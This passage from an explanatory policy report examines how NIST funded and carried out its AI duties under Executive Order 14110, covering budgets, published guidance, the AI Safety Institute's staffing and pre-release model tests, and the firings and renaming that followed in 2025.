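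The British government, whose spending Stevens had cited, committed an initial £100 million (about $125 million at 2023 exchange rates) to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The American institute could receive up to $30 million across FY2024 and FY2025, about a quarter as much, from the technology fund grant and $10 million a year from STRS. The comparison is rough because the American institute could also draw on NIST's existing laboratories and AI specialists, whose costs are not in the $30 million.

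### After FY2025

For FY2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, but Congress refused. The Senate Appropriations Committee puts NIST's total in the final bill at $1,847 million, including $1,250 million for research. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* reports that earmarks returned to STRS that year, so the research figure is not directly comparable with the earlier $857.2 million.

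According to *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026), the FY2026 money included $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, and $45 million for AI research. This breakdown needs some caution because the article treats the center and the institute as separate bodies. If the figures are right, NIST had $55 million for AI, more than the $35.0 million base in the FY2025 request but well short of the $82.7 million total the Biden administration sought.

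The American Leadership in AI Act would authorize money for the centre in FY2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Even if the bill became law, NIST would need a separate appropriation to spend that money.

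## What the shortfall did to NIST's AI work through 2024

NIST met most of the order's deadlines without new money from Congress, though some documents came late or only as drafts. Its director, Laurie Locascio, was therefore mostly right when she told Congress in May 2024 that the agency was on track. But NIST made much less progress on model testing, which needs permanent staff and equipment. The clearest harm from the budget cut was to work that had little to do with AI.

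### What NIST published

The table lists NIST's main products alongside the order's deadlines. The dates come from the January 2025 version of NIST's web page *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and from its 26 July 2024 announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*.

| Task | Deadline | What NIST published | Final version on time? |
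|---|---|---|---|
| Begin work on synthetic DNA screening | 27 April 2024 | Research agreement, 16 February 2024 | Yes; the order asked only for a start |
| Report on synthetic content | 26 June 2024 | Draft 29 April, final 20 November 2024 | No |
| Generative AI companion to the Risk Management Framework | 26 July 2024 | Draft 29 April, final 26 July 2024 | Yes |
| Secure software companion | 26 July 2024 | Draft 29 April, final 26 July 2024 | Yes |
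| Plan for promoting AI standards abroad | 26 July 2024 | Draft 29 April, final 26 July 2024 | Yes |
| Safety guidelines for dual-use foundation models | 26 July 2024 | First draft on misuse risk, 26 July 2024 | No |
| Testing environments | 26 July 2024 | Dioptra testing software, 26 July 2024 | In part |
| Guidelines on differential privacy | 29 October 2024 | Draft 11 December 2023 | No |

*NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* (Miller, 2024) describes the four drafts of April 2024 as "substantial but incremental". NIST (2024) promised final versions by the end of the year and published all four on time. The final generative AI companion covers 12 risks, such as easier cyberattacks and false output, and suggests just over 200 actions against them. The software companion adds the AI-specific danger that an attacker can corrupt a model by tampering with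 its training data.

The guidance on misuse was less advanced. It proposed seven ways developers could stop people from using their models to build biological weapons, attack computer systems or make sexual images of children. NIST took public comments on it until 9 September 2024, and in January 2025 NIST's web page still listed it as an initial draft. The page did not list a final guideline on red-teaming either, although writing one was among NIST's central tasks under the order.

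Commerce may have met the deadline for the synthetic content report. The order told it to send the report to the White House budget director and the national security adviser, which it could have done before NIST published the final text. NIST more clearly missed the deadline for the privacy guidelines. It had a draft six weeks after Biden signed the order, but the page listed no final version more than two months after the deadline. The page also left out one of the order's tasks, the guidelines to help agencies manage the risks of their own AI.

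Locascio's statement in May is thus accurate if a draft counts as meeting a deadline. According to Mintz's *Federal Agencies Take Sweeping Action on AI in Accordance with AI EO* (2024), the White House reported in April that agencies had completed every action due within 180 days on schedule, though it was assessing its own side's work, as Locascio was.

It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to money. The privacy guidelines stalled in the year of the budget cut, which is consistent with a shortage of funds. But NIST was also preparing five products for a single day in July, which would have delayed other documents even at a better-funded agency. The AI Safety Institute, which produced the misuse guidance, had no director until February 2024 and no head of AI safety until April. It had a first draft three months later, which was about as much as the timetable allowed.

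### From documents to model testing

The order also asked NIST to help provide testing environments. Dioptra, the software NIST released in July, lets users attack an AI model in various ways and measure how much worse it performs. It is free to download, which helps a small company or an agency check a developer's claims. But users have to supply their own models and computers, so Dioptra did not give the government a facility for testing the most advanced systems.

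NIST acknowledged that it had not yet built such a capacity. In written answers to the House Science Committee after the May hearing, NIST (2024) said the institute would "pilot" the testing of frontier models before their release, and that more money would let it turn the pilot into "a reliable apparatus". NIST also divided the roughly $50 million requested for FY2025 into $40.1 million for the institute and $9.9 million for AI work in its laboratories, a breakdown missing from the budget submission.

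The institute had few people to do this work. Five senior staff joined its director and chief technology officer in April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). They included Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, as head of AI safety. The Department of Commerce said another, the political scientist Rob Reich, was on leave from Stanford University. In October, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) put the institute's total staff at around a dozen. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave a range of 20 to 30 for the more established institutes worldwide, so the American one may have been somewhat larger than a dozen by then.

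Lack of money was only one reason the institute stayed small. Locascio told the May hearing that NIST was spending $6 million on it, FedScoop reported. The FY2024 law allowed up to $10 million, but to spend the rest, NIST would have had to take more from its other laboratories. The institute may also have lacked the staff to use the extra money. When Frank Lucas asked why its strategy had taken until 21 May, NIST replied that the institute had needed time to build its team and consult others. Pay was another obstacle, because the bill to let NIST hire more experts at special salaries never passed.

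On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on safety research, testing and evaluation, which NIST described as the first of their kind. Late that year it and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The two institutes examined the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. They also tested whether Claude's safeguards against harmful requests could withstand attack.

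These tests show that a very small office could examine leading models within about a year of its creation, though it depended heavily on others. The companies provided their models voluntarily, and the British institute, which had agreed in April to work closely with the American one, shared the testing. CSIS put the British budget at about £50 million ($65 million) a year, several times the American institute's.

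The institute received its $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund in July, and Locascio said in GSA's announcement that the grant would "speed up the development of AI testing capabilities". The agreements followed about six weeks later, too soon for the grant to explain them, since the companies had to negotiate terms first. But the grant could have paid for some of the later testing.

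### What other laboratories lost

Congress passed NIST's FY2024 budget in March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year, which made the $33 million cut to the agency's own research harder to absorb. NIST explained that so late in the year it had to find savings outside salaries, in grants, contracts and travel it had not yet committed to. Grants and similar awards accounted for $12.3 million of the cut. A forensic statistics centre led by Iowa State University lost the $3.8 million planned for its tenth and final year, which NIST said was "solely due to budgetary reductions".

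NIST also froze hiring and let go students and postdoctoral researchers working on standards for electric vehicles, clinical measurement and biology, as Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024) reported from the May hearing. Commerce still filled the institute's senior posts in April despite the freeze, which suggests that NIST was protecting its AI work.

NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which organizations around the world use to find known flaws in their software. In February 2024 it fell behind in processing new entries, and a backlog of thousands built up. This began before Congress enacted the cut, and Zoe Lofgren blamed it on the series of stopgap budgets that came first. After Congress passed the budget, NIST moved up to $8.5 million a year to the database by scaling back standards and testing for government identity cards, grants to universities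 and travel to standards meetings.

The order can explain only a small part of these losses. The cut was more than five times the $6 million that NIST was spending on the institute, so most of the losses would have happened without that spending. NIST did not name its AI duties as a cause. But the institute's money came from the same account, which added to the pressure on other work. Lucas said at the hearing that NIST's new responsibilities "may end up taking focus away from core NIST programs" (Taylor, 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*).

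NIST's AI programs also competed with each other for resources. Locascio told the committee that NIST had asked for extra money so the institute would not take resources from other AI research, such as helping organizations use the Risk Management Framework, according to Nextgov's *NIST’s emerging tech work will be ‘very difficult’ without sustained funding* (2024).

NIST's buildings were also in poor condition. Locascio (2024) testified in *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* that the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had found that about 63% of NIST's research facilities failed federal standards. Roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars. In Boulder, Colorado, power failures damaged equipment in an electronics laboratory, and in Gaithersburg, Maryland, poor environmental controls had shut down a service for calibrating radiation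 measurements. Lucas said that repairs and modernization could cost $5 billion to $6.6 billion over 12 years.

The decay of NIST's buildings began before the order and the FY2024 cut. Lofgren said the problems had been growing for 20 years. The cut to building upkeep probably delayed some repairs, but Locascio's examples concern physical laboratories, and NIST's work under the order consisted mainly of documents and software. The buildings matter more because they compete with the AI work for money. NIST's FY2025 request included $311.5 million for them, more than six times the increase it wanted for AI.

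### How NIST made up for missing money

NIST wrote much of the guidance with existing staff. Its AI Innovation Lab, which Bloomberg Government dates to 2018, coordinated the work, according to NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024). The institute's staff also helped with tasks outside model testing. Elham Tabassi and Mark Latonero, both on the institute's leadership team, helped write the four-author standards plan. Sharing staff let NIST meet deadlines without a new appropriation, but it also makes the cost of the order hard to separate from NIST's ordinary AI spending.

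The institute also had outside help available from its consortium, which began in February 2024 with more than 200 organizations, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon, according to CSIS. There is little evidence of how much work its members did. NIST announced five products in July and did not credit the consortium with any of them, although members may well have commented on drafts.

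NIST also awarded $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for an AI research centre, as much as it had been spending on the institute in May. The agency was cutting grants in other fields that year, so the award is another sign that it gave AI priority.

Araujo and colleagues report criticism that AI safety institutes' relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. Some of the companies that the American institute depended on for access to models also lobbied for it. On 21 October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the signers of a letter asking Congress to establish the institute in law.

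CSIS is more favourable, arguing that government institutes lack the financial self-interest that makes companies' own safety work suspect, though Microsoft helped fund its report. A better reason for confidence is that NIST published its drafts for public comment, which gave critics of the companies a chance to object. The concern about influence rests on the institute's dependence, not on a known case of a company changing a guideline or a test result.

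### What lasted after the order

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended NIST's duties under it but did not abolish the AI Safety Institute. Three days later he signed a new order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one. Locascio had left NIST at the start of the year, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, announced her departure in early February.

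On 19 February, news organizations reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The plan targeted people on probation, which usually covers an employee's first year in a federal job. Most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were on probation because the office was so new, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025). Yet three weeks earlier Howard Lutnick, the incoming Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's understanding of AI and called the agency "an essential hub of knowledge".

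A larger appropriation would not have prevented this. If Congress had granted the FY2025 request, the additional people NIST hired would also have been on probation. A law establishing the institute would have made it harder to close, but its staff would have been just as easy to dismiss. They were vulnerable mainly because the office was new and federal employment rules give recent hires less protection, and more money could not have changed that by February 2025.

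The institute survived under its new name. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan gave NIST many tasks, according to NIST's inventory of its AI duties. Some, such as evaluating frontier models for national security risks and helping to build a wider system of AI evaluation, closely resemble the old ones. Staffing was still in dispute in January 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House panel how agencies would carry out the administration's AI plans. Democrats on the panel pointed to the previous year's firings and questioned him about the government's technical workforce, Government Executive (2026) reported.
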